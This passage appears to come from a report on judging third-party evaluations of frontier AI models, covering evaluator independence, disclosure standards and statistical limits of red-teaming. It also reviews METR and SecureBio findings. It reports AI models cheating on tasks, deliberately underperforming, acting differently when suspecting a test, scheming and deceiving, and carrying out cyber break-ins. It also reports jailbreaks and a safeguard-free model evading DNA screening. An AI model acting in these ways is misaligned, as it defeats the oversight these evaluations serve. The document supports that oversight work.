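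Following the vaccine programme's example, a developer could hire two evaluators with different methods to test for the danger that matters most. This would cost more and take more staff time, but if one team's testing failed, the developer would still have the other's results. If the two sets of results disagreed, the developer would know to investigate further before relying on either.

The comparison with public purchasing fails in one important way, because a developer may benefit from a bad evaluation. A health department that buys bad gowns is harmed because it wanted good ones, whereas a lenient report can help a developer release its model on time. Controls that protect buyers from poor suppliers do little when the buyer would be happy with one. Even an accurate record would be a warning sign if it showed that the developer chose an evaluator for being fast and easy to work with.

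Outsiders also have much less power over a private company than over a government. Good Law Project could take the government to court, and the National Audit Office could inspect its files. A rejected AI evaluator usually has no right to challenge the developer's choice, and the public has no right to see the developer's reasons. To allow similar scrutiny, the developer would have to publish its record of the decision, or at least give it to an auditor or board committee that could criticise it.

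An AI evaluation is also harder to check than a gown, which a laboratory can test for sterility.

Competition on price matters less for a developer than for a government agency. If a developer pays $200,000 for an evaluation that another evaluator would have done for $150,000, its shareholders lose the extra $50,000, not the public. A developer in a hurry can reasonably skip the bidding, as long as it keeps a record of why it chose that evaluator.

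## How to judge a rushed evaluation from its report

Most people who want to judge an evaluation have only the evaluator's report, or a paragraph about it in the developer's system card, and will never see the contract, the transcripts or the unreleased model. A careful reader can still learn a lot from the report or the paragraph, because evaluators, developers and governments have all described what a good report should contain.

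### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the voluntary standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, and the standard's checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

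SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it meets each part. Its public reports are supposed to tell readers:

- which versions of the model it had for each test, for how long, and whether this was enough to judge the risk
- whether anyone funded the work, and any other conflicts of interest
- which tests, tools and settings it used, and the results
- whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

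The standard also expects evaluators to control their own methods and analysis.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* states before its first finding that the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and that, except where METR notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist's employment question covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. METR could correctly answer "No" even though one evaluator on its assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, in contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Section 2.2 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. A completed checklist is therefore a good start, but readers should also look for recent jobs, job offers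 and investments by rivals.

### What other guidance adds

AEF-1 mostly covers the conditions of an evaluation, while OpenAI's May 2026 playbook concentrates on whether the result is valid. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim they tested and to report how they checked for five problems: cheating, refusals, answers the model already knew, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

These checks can change a result substantially. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours.

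A check can make a result harder to interpret. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. The model may have behaved well only because of that suspicion.

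The playbook also recommends calling a score a lower bound if it was still rising when the evaluator ran out of budget. It doesn't cover who paid for the evaluation or who controlled the wording, so readers need AEF-1 as well. In the playbook, OpenAI warns that evaluators who give an attack too large a budget may overstate the danger. This is true, but a developer could use it to dismiss almost any successful attack that took a lot of effort.

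In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which AISI describes as the network's first best-practice document. The government network has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. The document recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they start, record each change to a test as they go, and compare automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample.

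The network's guidance is less useful for rushed work than it sounds, because it doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results. It also leaves open whether running a test with less computing power counts as good practice, which an evaluator with four days would want to know.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to report uncertainty and possible sources of error. It also tells them to withhold details that could enable misuse, so readers shouldn't mark a report down for leaving out a virus protocol, for example.

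*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At AAL-2, they rely less on the company's word, see more non-public information and look at risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

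An evaluation lasting a few days could hardly get beyond AAL-1. That isn't a criticism of the evaluator, but the developer shouldn't present the result as an inspection of the whole company.

### Eight questions for a reader

The questions below are in the order that saves the most time. If an evaluator tested the wrong claim or the wrong version of the model, the quality of the rest of the evaluation hardly matters.

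1. What claim did the evaluator test, and does the release depend on it?
2. Which version did it test, and how does anyone know that customers got the same one?
3. How many business days did it have, and what did it leave out?
4. Which tools and budget did it give the model, and were scores still rising at the end?
5. How did it check for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and underperformance?
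6. Who paid, and who controlled the method and the conclusions?
7. What did the developer remove, and did that affect the conclusions?
8. What did the developer change because of the findings, and when?

A missing answer should make the reader trust the conclusion less, whatever the reason. The evaluator may have done good work under a contract that forbids it to say more.

### SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

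SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology skills before OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The table applies the eight questions to SecureBio's public summary, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Question | Answer in the summary | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the model can do in biology and, separately, how well its safeguards work | The two results need separate judgements |
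| Version | A checkpoint described to SecureBio as the launch candidate, and a helpful-only version of it | Good evidence about those checkpoints, slightly weaker evidence about the product |
| Time | Not stated | Nobody can tell from the summary what SecureBio had to skip |
| Tools and budget | OpenAI's advice on drawing out ability; some scores with and without its Codex tool | SecureBio made a real effort to avoid scores that were too low |
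| Distortions | The model refused the hardest planning steps in a protein-design test | Its ability at those steps is unknown |
| Money and control | SecureBio chose the methods; funding not stated | Good on control, incomplete on money |
| Redactions | Not stated | Unknown |
| Changes | None reported | No evidence that the findings affected the launch |

A reader should look for the access window, the funding and any redactions in SecureBio's full technical report before drawing conclusions from their absence.

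SecureBio had several checkpoints and presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", carefully wording this as something it had been told. An evaluator can partly check such a statement by running a few of the same tests on the public model. A large difference in scores would show that the report described a different version, though similar scores would not prove that the two versions were identical.

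The ability results are fairly convincing even without knowing how long SecureBio had. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Its largest gain over GPT-5.5 was about nine points, to 68%, on a test of facts that only a handful of specialists know. Too little time can make a model look weaker than it is, but is unlikely to produce scores this high. The main worry with a high score is that the answers had leaked.

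SecureBio asked both versions of the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version with safeguards refused outright. The helpful-only version evaded a commercial screening tool in the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

The safeguard figures are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts. A reader needs both the refusal rate on high-risk prompts and the answer rate on safe ones, because a model could refuse every dangerous prompt by refusing everything.

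The refusal rate doesn't measure how useful the model's responses to high-risk prompts would be to a criminal. It's also unclear from the summary whether OpenAI's content filters, which were off during the tests of ability, were on for this test. A 66% refusal rate would be much worse with every filter running than with none. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after the limited release, so the result could influence a wider release but not the first one.

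### What a few days of failed attacks can show

If red-teamers attack a model's safeguards and every attempt fails, a reader can use the number of attempts, *n*, to calculate an upper bound on the chance *p* that an attempt works. If *p* is the same for each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

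SecureBio had four days with Astra. Four testers who each make 15 attempts a day would make 240 attempts in that time and 1,200 in 20 days.

| Business days | Failed attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing an attack that works once in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 1.25% | 30% |
| 10 | 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.2% |

If the public made a million similar attempts, the four-day result would be compatible with up to 12,500 successes and the 20-day result with up to 2,500, a fifth as many. Even 20 days of failed attempts therefore can't show that a widely used model has no vulnerabilities.

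The true bound is usually higher than the one in the table because attempts are rarely independent. If 240 prompts are variations on 12 ideas, and all the variations on an idea tend to fail together, the testers have learned little more than they would from 12 attempts. The bound would be above 20%, not 1.25%.

Skilled attackers also adapt. They work out what triggered each refusal and change the next prompt, so their chance of success can rise as they go. For example, AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the whole set of test requests. A count of their failed attempts before they found it might have looked reassuring. No single success rate describes attempts both before and after such a discovery, and someone who buys or copies the finished attack can skip the search.

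Extra days let red-teamers make more attempts, follow up a partial success, build software around it and try ideas that need preparation. The formula counts only attempts, so 3/*n* is best treated as the most optimistic reading of a clean result.

A reader can reasonably give little weight to a four-day test that finds no failures, but a failure that testers do find is much stronger evidence. If one attack in 240 gets working instructions for a nerve agent, the model has that vulnerability, however short the test was. The reader should still ask whether the attack works again, whether an expert confirmed that the answer was dangerous, and whether the released version has the same fault. The success rate is also uncertain, because one success in 240 is compatible with anything from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40. But a developer can't fairly dismiss the finding because the testers had only four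 days.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Some outside reports assess a developer's argument instead of testing its model. Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) rested on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that existing controls would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

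On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe in July 2026 had been low. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

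METR agreed that the risk was low, but the most important detail is that this conclusion depends on the model's limited abilities. It may stop being true when the next model is more capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when they no longer hold. METR's assumption was already in doubt when its review appeared, because Anthropic had a newer model by then.

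The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have reached this view. The withheld material didn't reverse METR's conclusion about the overall risk, but it gave METR less reason to base that conclusion on the safeguards.

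The terms of the review also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same after Anthropic's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed one, the public might never have heard of it.

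METR had much better access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) uses extensive non-public data to examine the danger that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by mid-July.

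The two reviews cover different dangers, so better access may not explain the sharper finding. METR had also been critical in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from those of the company's staff. These reviews show how useful that is, because readers learn far more when an evaluator agrees with a company for different reasons than when it simply endorses the company's conclusion.

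### When outside findings changed something

The best evidence that a developer took an evaluation seriously is that the developer changed something because of it. The easiest examples to find are quick fixes to safeguards. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acted on the most notable of the 47 prompt-injection findings from two outside groups. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

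Changes to a release are rarer and harder to attribute. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. But it said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in the early version, so it might have done this without Apollo's advice.

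Comments from outside assessors also led OpenAI to change its retraining experiments on gpt-oss. METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025, according to its *Updates*. Readers can therefore compare METR's account of the changes with OpenAI's, which is better than relying on OpenAI's alone.

In other cases, only a document changed. METR (2026) reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, then a revision it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. A more accurate report is useful, but customers had been using the model since 5 February.

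An outside review can also help before the evaluator has found anything. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to give METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the company's July search for break-ins by Claude had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

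System cards often describe changes made in response to external testing too vaguely to check. A sentence like "we incorporated feedback from external testers" could refer to a major fix or a trivial one. A developer that wants credit for acting on a finding should describe the fault, the change and the date, and state whether the same evaluator retried the attack on the released version.
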